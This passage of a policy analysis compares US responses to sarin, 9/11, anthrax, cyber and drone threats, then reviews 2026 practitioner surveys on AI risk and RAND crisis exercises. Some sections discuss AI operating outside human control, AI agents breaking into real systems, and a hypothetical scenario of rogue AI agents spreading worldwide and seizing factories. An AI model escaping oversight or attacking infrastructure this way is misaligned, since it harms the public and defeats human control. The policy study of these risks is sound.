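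The United States reacted quickly to Aum's attack in Tokyo, even though it happened abroad. In the White House directive *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (21 June 1995), President Clinton told agencies that there was "no higher priority" than keeping weapons of mass destruction away from hostile terrorist groups. The Oklahoma City bombing that April, in which a fertilizer bomb killed 168 people, had also put terrorism high on his agenda. But Richard Clarke, who later coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, cited Aum as proof that terrorists had begun using weapons of mass destruction. Senator Sam Nunn held hearings on the group that autumn and called a terrorist attack the country's "top national security threat for years to come", as The Spokesman-Review reported.

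Nunn then co-sponsored the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, which became law in September 1996, 18 months after the attack. It paid for the Pentagon to train and equip the firefighters, police and medical crews who would arrive first at a chemical or biological attack. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost at $36 million in the first year and at least $157 million over five years.

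Local officials praised the training, but the auditors found that nobody had worked out which places were most at risk. The Pentagon chose the 120 largest cities by population alone, and 44 of them were within 30 miles of another on the list. The 120 cities held 22% of Americans, while training the 120 largest metropolitan areas would have covered 64%. The FBI had found no credible threat of such an attack in any of the seven cities the auditors visited, and the intelligence agencies still expected terrorists to rely mainly on explosives for the next decade.

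Aum's record also gave grounds for less alarm. The group had plenty of money and trained staff, and it tried anthrax and botulinum toxin before and alongside sarin, but its biological attacks seem to have hurt nobody. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took this as a sign that large-scale biological terrorism was much harder than many people claimed. Still, the programme was badly designed more than it was excessive, since $157 million was a small sum for a country of that size and the same crews could use the training after a chemical accident.

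Congress did little about the chemicals themselves. General security rules for high-risk chemical plants came only in 2007, and Congress let them lapse in 2023. It did act on pathogens, ordering controls on shipping the most dangerous ones after a man linked to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by post in 1995.

### September 2001

The most serious general warning before September 2001 came from the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Its 14 members included former legislators, government officials and military leaders, so it was hard to dismiss as alarmist. In *Road Map for National Security*, published on 31 January 2001, the commission judged a direct attack on American soil likely within 25 years and wrote that the government had "no coherent or integrated governmental structures" to deal with it. It proposed turning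 FEMA, the federal disaster relief agency, into a National Homeland Security Agency with a seat in the cabinet.

Very little happened after the report. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 3 April (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001), and a congressman introduced a bill. In May President Bush asked Vice President Cheney to review preparedness for such attacks, but the review had barely begun by September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* treats the report as one of several early warnings that the country ignored. Politicians were under no public pressure to act on it. The 9/11 Commission found no major national survey from 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 that asked Americans about terrorism.

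Officials received more pointed warnings in secret. The president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. Two CIA analysts saw his questions as a chance to explain that they did, and the result was the briefing article of 6 August, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It was the 36th on the subject that year, according to an excerpt in War on the Rocks. Officials had a named enemy and a likely country, but no date, place or method. Dahl's theory of warning would roughly predict how they responded.

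The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and this time the government moved on almost everything at once:

- The United States went to war in Afghanistan after 26 days.
- Congress widened surveillance powers in the Patriot Act after 45 days.
- Congress ordered a federal takeover of airport screening in November 2001.
- Congress merged 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The idea resembled the Hart-Rudman proposal, but on a much larger scale.
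- In December 2004, five months after the 9/11 Commission reported, Congress created a director of national intelligence and a permanent counterterrorism centre.

Some of the response to the September 11 attacks clearly matched the threat. Terrorists had taken over cockpits, so airlines installed doors that an intruder couldn't break down. But in 2015 a suicidal Germanwings co-pilot used one of those doors to lock out his captain and crashed the plane, killing 150 people. The larger measures are harder to defend. The new Department of Homeland Security absorbed FEMA, and many critics blamed the department's preoccupation with terrorism for the poor response when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The NSA collected the phone records of most Americans for years. In 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which that programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of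 a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the country.

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States had spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They calculated that, to justify its cost, this spending would have had to stop about four attacks a day on the scale of the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square. The spending would be much easier to justify if it stopped even a few attacks like those of 2001, but nobody can show whether it did.

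Hardly anyone proposed limiting airliners. Congress did order security checks on people who wanted to learn to fly large aircraft, but only on foreigners.

### The anthrax letters

A week after the attacks, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores, first to news organizations and then to two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Officials at first closely examined whether al Qaeda or Iraq was responsible. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences said in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

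US civilian spending on biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion the next year. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. The government also installed sensors in more than 30 cities to detect airborne pathogens, and they produced dozens of false alarms. In December 2002 it announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, a disease that had not infected anyone for 24 years. Fewer than 40,000 accepted the vaccine, which has rare but serious side effects.

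Some of the money helped against a different danger. The office that Congress created in 2006 to develop countermeasures later paid for much of the work on American coronavirus vaccines. The benefit came from preparing for disease in general, and the smallpox campaign and the sensors contributed little to it.

Pathogen rules became much stricter too. The 1996 controls had covered only laboratories that shipped dangerous pathogens. The Patriot Act made it a crime to possess them without a legitimate purpose, and a June 2002 law required every laboratory holding them to register and its staff to pass FBI checks. Some scientists destroyed old collections rather than keep them under the new rules. This counts as restraint because people gave something up, and it has lasted.

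But the government was also paying for many more laboratories. The number of registered sites at the second-highest level of containment more than tripled between 2004 and 2008, to over 1,300. Congress's auditors found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all such laboratories or judging how many the country needed. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, argued that the expansion gave more people the access and skills for another attack. If the FBI was right about Ivins, Ebright had a good point, since the only deadly biological attack in recent American history came from inside a biodefence laboratory.

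Accidents became a problem as well. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, an animal disease on the government's list, and the university failed to report it. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which enforced many of the rules, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. The next year the Pentagon discovered that an Army site in Utah had for about a decade been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead.

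Biodefence can also alarm other countries. Soviet scientists doubted Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons even when the American programme was shrinking, and an expanding programme is harder to explain.

### Computer networks

According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, in June 1983 and asked his top general whether that could really happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. This led to the first important American directive on computer security, which Reagan signed in September 1984. It made the NSA responsible for securing government computers and gave it a role in advising private companies.

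Congress objected to giving a spy agency influence over civilian systems. A law that took effect in 1988 gave responsibility for unclassified civilian computers to the government's standards bureau, which had far less money and expertise than the spy agency. Officials had acted before a serious attack, and legislators had respectable reasons for undoing part of that action.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and clogged each machine it reached. By rough guesses, it hit 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and pass on fixes. Morris was convicted under a 1986 hacking law and got probation and a fine. Companies patched the flaws he had used but owed their customers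 nothing for selling flawed software. One of the flaws was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, and attackers kept exploiting the same kind of error for decades.

In June 1997 the Pentagon ran its own test, an exercise called Eligible Receiver. About 25 NSA specialists posed as foreign hackers, using only equipment and software that anyone could get. They had two weeks, but Kaplan writes that they were inside the military's networks within four days. They also showed how they could have disrupted power and emergency phone lines in several cities. Real intrusions followed in February 1998, when hackers broke into Pentagon computers during preparations for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials feared that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

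In a 1995 directive, President Clinton had already told the attorney general to review the weak points of critical infrastructure. That review led to a commission and then, in May 1998, to a directive on protecting the infrastructure. OODA Loop (2003) attributes both this directive and a companion directive on counterterrorism to a broader change in how Washington saw threats at home. The Pentagon set up a small task force to defend its networks in December 1998, 18 months after the exercise.

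From then on, defence and offence grew inside the same organizations. The defence secretary had authorized the NSA to develop techniques for attacking computers in March 1997, three months before Eligible Receiver showed how exposed American networks were. In 2000 the Pentagon made the command that ran the defensive task force responsible for computer attack as well. In October 2008 NSA analysts found malicious software on classified military networks. It had apparently arrived on a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East, and officials suspected Russian intelligence. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later called it the worst breach of American military computers to date. The clean-up took about 14 months.

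In June 2009, eight months after the discovery, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which began work in May 2010. It put the military's network defenders and attackers under one commander, the director of the NSA. This made practical sense because people who know how to break into a network know how to protect one. According to reporters who spoke to officials, the United States and Israel were meanwhile using a computer worm, later known as Stuxnet, to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges. Neither government has formally admitted it.

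An agency responsible for both defense and attack faces a conflict when it finds a flaw in popular software, because it can either report the flaw or save it for an attack. The NSA kept one in Windows secret for its own use. Somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it, and in May 2017 other hackers used the tool in an attack that forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

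Software makers faced very little regulation throughout this period. The 2003 national strategy relied on the market and voluntary cooperation, and standard contracts let companies disclaim liability for flaws. In 2002, after a series of damaging worms had hit its customers, Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and search for flaws, though no law required it to. In 2012 the Senate blocked a bill on protecting critical infrastructure, even after its sponsors made the security standards voluntary. The European Union adopted broad duties for makers of software and connected devices in 2024. Most are due to apply from December 2027, 39 years after the Morris worm.

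Security agencies did fight hard to restrict encryption, which is defensive software. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition for export purposes, and it relaxed most of the remaining controls only in 2000. Encryption protects data from thieves, but it also made it harder for the agencies to spy on foreigners. An agency may well support limits on a technology that interferes with its work.

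### Small drones

Aum had experimented with remote-controlled helicopters for spraying sarin but crashed them. By the 2010s anyone could buy a small drone that nearly flew itself. In 2013 a protester landed one in front of the German chancellor, and in 2015 a hobbyist accidentally crashed another on the White House lawn.

Islamic State, which then held much of Iraq and Syria, turned cheap drones into weapons. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters brought one down, and it exploded as they examined it, killing two of them. In the battle for Mosul, the group's drones dropped grenades on Iraqi troops with some accuracy. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said in May 2017 that about 70 drones had flown in one 24-hour period and had nearly halted the Iraqi advance. American jets controlled the sky above the drones, but for a while the troops could only shoot at them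 with rifles.

The military response took months. Forces in Iraq received jammers and bombed the group's workshops. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the drones, used software to stop them from flying over much of Iraq and Syria, but skilled users could bypass this restriction.

In the United States, security officials who jammed or shot down a drone could break laws written to protect aircraft and private communications. In October 2018, two years after the deaths in Iraq, Congress gave the Homeland Security and Justice departments power to track, seize or destroy threatening drones near certain sites and events. Congress left out state and local police, who are usually closest to an incident, and set the powers to expire after four years. Civil liberties groups objected that officials could intercept a drone's signals without a warrant. The law seems reasonably well matched to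 the threat, though it was slow to arrive.

Limits on drones themselves came mainly from the aviation regulator, which was worried about collisions. In 2015 it began requiring owners to register their drones. A court struck down that rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it within months. In 2021 the regulator finalized a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity. This helps the police find careless pilots, but it doesn't stop a terrorist from building a drone that broadcasts nothing.

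### How the responses compare

| Case | What officials knew beforehand | Time from the event to the main responses | Limits on the technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aum, Tokyo attack | A sarin attack nine months earlier, and chemical traces near Aum's compound | US directive, 3 months; preparedness law, 18 months | Japan banned sarin within about a month; US chemical plant rules took 12 years |
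| September 2001 | A named enemy and a general plan to attack the United States | War, 26 days; Patriot Act, 45 days; new department, 14 months | Security checks on foreign flight students |
| Anthrax letters | Aum's failed attempts, and a man buying plague by post | Law on bioterrorism, 8 months | Registration of laboratories and FBI checks on staff |
| Computer intrusions | Warnings from 1983 onward | Response team, weeks after the 1988 worm; Cyber Command, ordered 8 months after the 2008 breach | Almost none on software makers |
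| Islamic State drones | Stunts and accidents | Battlefield jammers, months; domestic powers, 2 years | Registration and identity broadcasts, mainly for air safety |

Once an attack was large or hit the agencies' own people, a substantial response usually followed within a year or two. Delays before that point were much longer and sometimes continued after a first attack. These cases support the first half of the prediction, but only if officials knew who the attacker was or saw damage too great to ignore. Knowing which technology the attacker had used was not enough.

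Most of the responses were defensive, and airliners, software and drones stayed on sale largely unchanged. The number of legitimate users seems to explain much of this. Strict rules on software would have burdened millions of people and some powerful companies, whereas only a few thousand scientists handled the most dangerous pathogens, and the government paid many of them. Sarin had almost no lawful users. Frontier AI has few developers, just as few laboratories handled those pathogens, but it has an enormous number of customers. After an attack, it might therefore be feasible to regulate developers but not users.

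Overreaction is harder to judge, because a successful precaution and a needless one can look the same afterwards. The clearest excesses are programmes in which the government's own reviewers could find no benefit, such as the collection of phone records. Most followed the attacks of 2001, when fear was greatest, and most expanded powers that agencies already had or wanted. Funding also created groups with an interest in keeping the programmes going. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* reported that by 2002 more than 40 federal bodies had a role in fighting terrorism, that their assistance programmes overlapped, and that nobody had yet defined what preparedness was supposed to achieve.

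Terrorist groups can't join an arms race the way a state can, and in most of these cases nobody needed to worry that a rival would gain from American restraint. Even so, limits on technology were uncommon. States were among the attackers in the case of computer networks, and there the government built up its own ability to attack while still discovering how badly its defences worked.

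## What national security practitioners say in surveys

The best evidence of what American national security practitioners think about AI comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 people answered more than 70 questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped design it.

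### Who answered, and when

Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and their median experience was ten years. Among them, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the president's executive office and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one of the authors, Bridget Williams, as saying that the Forecasting Research Institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

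The 87% figure combines current and former officials. Former officials can speak more freely than current ones but no longer decide what their agencies do, so a separate figure for each group would be useful.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The White House issued its June orders during the survey, but companies disclosed most of that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems after it closed. In the survey's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said she was sure those incidents would have influenced the results. The survey is therefore a baseline, and repeating it would show how much the incidents changed people's minds.

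### What worries them

When respondents chose their top three AI threats to American national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, both at 39%.

So most of these practitioners didn't need a terrorist attack to persuade them that misuse was a serious threat. But "adversarial misuse" could mean use by a terrorist with access to a chatbot or by the Chinese armed forces, and these call for different responses. Respondents also ranked the possibility that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority among their top three military concerns, which gives those who share that concern a reason to speed up American AI development.

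Respondents also took loss of control seriously. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or higher. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75% and answers clustering toward both ends.

Respondents thought a catastrophe was much less likely. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance below 5%. Many respondents must therefore expect a loss of control that people recover from or survive without enormous harm. An official who thinks this way could be quite worried about AI agents and still not support drastic limits on building them.

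Respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come first, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. If the sceptics are right, waiting for clear evidence could fail even if agencies respond well to the evidence they get.

Many respondents doubted that agencies would respond well. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." When asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies.

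In open comments, respondents complained that the government lacked technical staff and could not test frontier models independently. They said it therefore had to rely on the companies that sell the models, which could use that position to shape policy in their favour. In one of the few opposing comments, a respondent said that leaders had focused too much on risk and that this was limiting innovation.

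### Restraint and speed

Respondents were close to evenly divided on whether to prioritize speed or safety in AI development. The largest group, 38%, chose a balanced approach, while 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed, a gap of about three people. Twelve percent strongly favored safety, compared with 2% who strongly favored speed.

Arms control was more popular. Sixty-one percent of respondents said the United States should pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% said it shouldn't, and 17% were uncertain. Most of the others gave conditional support, and some of them doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. When respondents rated six ways of reducing catastrophic risk, international coordination came last. Many respondents therefore want the United States to negotiate limits but don't expect much from the negotiations.

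They also chose red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments should rule out:

| Proposed red line | Chosen by |
| --- | --- |
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| AI may not escalate an operation on its own | 65% |
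| No lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Respondents who left a red line off their lists did not necessarily oppose it. Still, the order of support resembles the history of earlier weapons, in which governments most readily gave up what their armed forces could do without. The most popular red line, keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands, is already American policy, so the Pentagon would give up almost nothing by accepting it. Weapons that can choose to kill without a human's approval are more tempting to armed forces, and a ban on them had much less support.

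All of these are limits on how people use AI, the kind that Vaynman and Volpe recommended. Only 10% of respondents wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although leading companies are working hard to build them.

Most respondents also wanted the armed forces to use more AI. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity for it to make the military more effective, and in about a quarter of the comments on what holds adoption back, respondents blamed slow procurement. Wanting the Pentagon to buy AI faster is consistent with wanting developers to build it more carefully, but a rival would see only the faster buying.

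Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Respondents could see a higher risk as a reason for talks or for more weapons, and the figure doesn't show which. None of the published results shows what they would want after an AI-enabled attack, which is the situation the prediction is about.

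### What the 61% figure means

The most widely publicized result is that 61% of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated it like this:

1. Respondents chose a range for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.
2. They also chose a range for the most risk that society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.
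3. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. In the whole survey, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.
4. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one.

The 61% combines the 25 people who put the risk above their limit with the 9 who put it in the same range as their limit. These 34 people are 31% of all respondents. The 9 ties are ambiguous, because two answers in the same range could differ slightly in either direction. Without them, the figure is 45% of the 56, which is less than a majority.

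Even the 25 didn't necessarily want the United States to slow down. Their risk estimates covered AI of any origin, but their limit was on the risk they would accept in pursuing AI leadership. Somebody who expects a catastrophe from a careless Chinese laboratory could estimate a risk far above their limit and still want American developers to hurry. This situation matches the version of the simple racing game in which one racer is enough to create the danger.

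Twenty-five experienced practitioners think the world is running more risk than AI leadership is worth, which is still striking. But the question about speed and safety is a better guide to what respondents want done, and they were divided on it.

### How far to trust the results

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others and offered $150 to each person who finished the survey. Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. Officials who consider the subject overblown had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

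The small samples would make the results imprecise even if IST had picked people at random. A random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin would be about 13 points for the 56 people behind the 61% figure, about 15 for the 42 who answered each of the optional sections on cyber and nuclear weapons, and about 20 for the 25 who answered on chemical and biological weapons.

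Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that 57% thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, but did not mention that this figure came from the group of 42. In the same group, nobody was highly confident of regaining control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had built and set up the system.

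Some of IST's own summaries also differ from the detailed results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page repeats the first error in this table:

| Summary | Detailed result |
| --- | --- |
| 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years (press release) | The median respondent put the probability at 33% |
| 93% favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks (press release) | 93% of 42 people favoured some kind of standard, and 26% chose mandatory federal rules across all sectors |
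| 70% said AI already raises the risk of bioweapons, and 33% said it will within two to three years (a speaker at the launch) | 33% said it already does and 37% said it will within two to three years, in a group of 25 |
| 79% had confidence in testing and 74% in technical safeguards (the report's summary of its policy section) | 74% and 69% |
| A majority of respondents put catastrophe risk at or above their limit (the report's foreword) | 34 of the 56 who answered both questions, out of 111 respondents |

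Most of these slips make respondents sound more alarmed or more united than they were. The press release's title comes from one respondent's comment that safety would probably keep taking a back seat to rapid deployment.

The funding is also a reason for caution. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry used the results to argue for detailed talks with China and wider use of existing executive powers. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The detailed results deserve more trust than the publicity, because the full report explains the limits of its sample and includes findings that do not help the case for slowing AI down, such as the near tie between speed and safety.

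### What military officers say

Surveys of serving officers avoid some of these problems because researchers can question a whole class at a military college. But the questions are narrower and mostly about using AI.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested what makes senior American officers trust AI. In October 2023, he gave officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges a series of descriptions of an AI system that the US Army uses in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the system's precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and whether regulations covered the system. The officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

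Average trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. International regulation raised trust, so these officers apparently didn't see rules only as a handicap. Lushenko had also expected officers to trust a system more if America's adversaries also used AI, but this isn't among the factors he found to matter.

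Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them. A rival's possession of an AI weapon can be a strong reason for an officer to want the United States to buy one, even though it is no reason to think that the American version works.

Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. They received 134 responses, a response rate of 69%. Many officers insisted that humans must keep responsibility for lethal force. But opinion changed markedly between the two years on whether armed forces should restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, most of the written answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that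 limits would give the adversary the advantage.

That restriction was much tighter than any in the American questions about arms control, and officers who reject it might still accept a verified treaty. Finland also has a long border with Russia, and the officers cited Russia's use of AI as a reason to keep up. Even so, their reasoning is a simple case of the security dilemma. They became less willing to accept limits on AI as its military uses became more familiar.

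Evidence from other countries is limited. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, which found that senior British officers' attitudes depended on much the same factors as the Americans' did. Defense One (2026) reported on a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the study suggested that training could make personnel less likely to defer to a machine's advice, but said the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

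Overall, the officers want AI weapons and want humans in charge of them. Unlike most of IST's respondents, they might have to fight an enemy equipped with AI.

### Is there a gap between judgment and action?

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrote the foreword to the IST report. They argue that the national security community has already judged AI largely correctly, but that this has not been enough to make its institutions act. They describe this "gap between judgment and action" as the finding that underlies all the others.

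If they are right, the prediction is doubtful, because it depends on agencies acting once the people in them recognize the danger. Zegart's findings on intelligence reform make their claim plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

Respondents largely agreed about misuse, nuclear decisions and the value of testing, but they disagreed about how fast to develop AI, how likely a loss of control is and how much risk to accept. An agency would have to settle those last three questions before doing anything drastic.

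The survey also recorded respondents' opinions of agencies, not what the agencies had done. Fifty-nine percent named speed of response as the most significant gap, but the survey didn't measure how large that gap is. The claim that no process exists for acting on a sign of lost control comes from optional written comments. The complaints are still worth taking seriously, particularly because so many respondents have worked in the institutions they criticize.

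The respondents' views may also differ from their colleagues'. Many wrote that the national security community underestimates AI and is slow to adapt. If they are right, the wider community hasn't reached the conclusion that Shanahan and Reiner attribute to it, and agencies may be slow because most of their staff aren't very worried. The survey can't rule this out because its respondents already work on AI.

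The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) partly assumed this gap before it ran the survey, though the assumption may well be correct. Shanahan and Reiner write that IST commissioned the survey out of concern that the conversation about AI was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". IST's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which industry participants waited for officials to use powerful AI tools decisively, while officials replied that industry had the expertise.

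Agencies were busy carrying out the June orders while the survey was under way. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy had ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, but only 29% of respondents leaned toward speed. This suggests that the disagreement is at least as much about what direction action should take as about whether anyone acts.

In one case, legislators moved toward what practitioners wanted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is close to the red line that 96% of respondents chose. The committee left out a proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting as well.

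## What exercises and forecasts say officials would do

Crisis exercises address how people would respond to an AI-enabled attack, a question IST's survey left open. Organizers describe such an attack to a group of officials or experts and ask for their advice. A few writers have also predicted when governments would step in, and some of those dates have passed.

### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at exposing options that nobody has prepared and confusion over who is in charge, but exposing these weaknesses doesn't ensure that they get fixed. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. Agencies were unsure who was leading the response, and states struggled to find out where to ask for equipment. Many of the same problems came back when the coronavirus arrived a few months later.

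Exercises are much worse at predicting what officials would choose, because players lose nothing if they recommend a war. Players also talk for a few hours instead of weeks, and no company lobbies them.

Participants in an exercise also know things that real officials might not. Once the facilitator announces that AI agents carried out an attack, nobody can dispute it. Real investigators might need months to establish that, and secrecy might keep the best evidence from most of the government. So an exercise mostly tests what people would do once AI's role was clear.

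### RAND's exercises

RAND, an American research organization, has run the largest known set of AI crisis exercises. In October 2025 RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. Girven said the goal was "not prediction but preparedness".

Each exercise session lasts two hours. In the best-documented sessions, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, in a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future. They hear a briefing and recommend a response. Then they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and recommend a response again.

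Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions about rogue AI. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world and taking over factories. What players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected:

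- **China**: treat the attack as an act of war and act first to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists**: build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI**: work with China immediately to lock down networks.

After the Matsumoto sarin attack, governments that didn't know who the attacker was did very little. Players in the exercise were more inclined to act, and the possibility of further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive measures. In their position, a wrong guess about the attacker could start a war, and the United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help in the same week.

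Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players also repeatedly asked for things the government doesn't have: a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down the rest, a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days, an existing back channel to Beijing, and backups for finance, food and health care. They were unsure how to fight the agents, and their suggestions ranged from cutting off a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

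In every session, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan for developing it quickly during the attack. None of the 12 capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list would limit how companies train or release models. This may be partly because the note-takers were looking for tools to manage a crisis rather than for new laws. Still, players mostly wanted defence and faster adoption, even though the scenario depicted a very clear loss of control.

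Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in a single session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations, so these results reflect the views of think tank analysts more than those of government officials.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario without an attack, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players often recommended investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive government data for American companies. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI development or slow China's, while those who worried more about safety would have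 given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to take steps that might destabilize relations with China. The simple racing game predicts this when the advantage *a* is large.

Players responded more defensively to biological misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. The American government responded similarly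 to the anthrax letters, by spending heavily on biodefence.

RAND's European branch ran a related exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, so the exercise is better evidence about governments than the American sessions, which included many analysts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how the players dealt with FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

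The players' government had backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so restraining the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. The players had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on the company's account of its risks. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

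The officials knew that criminals were using AI, but they still had to decide whether it was serious enough to justify emergency measures. This suggests that even a clear attack may not produce a quick response. However, the officials also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and support for lasting reforms, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest.

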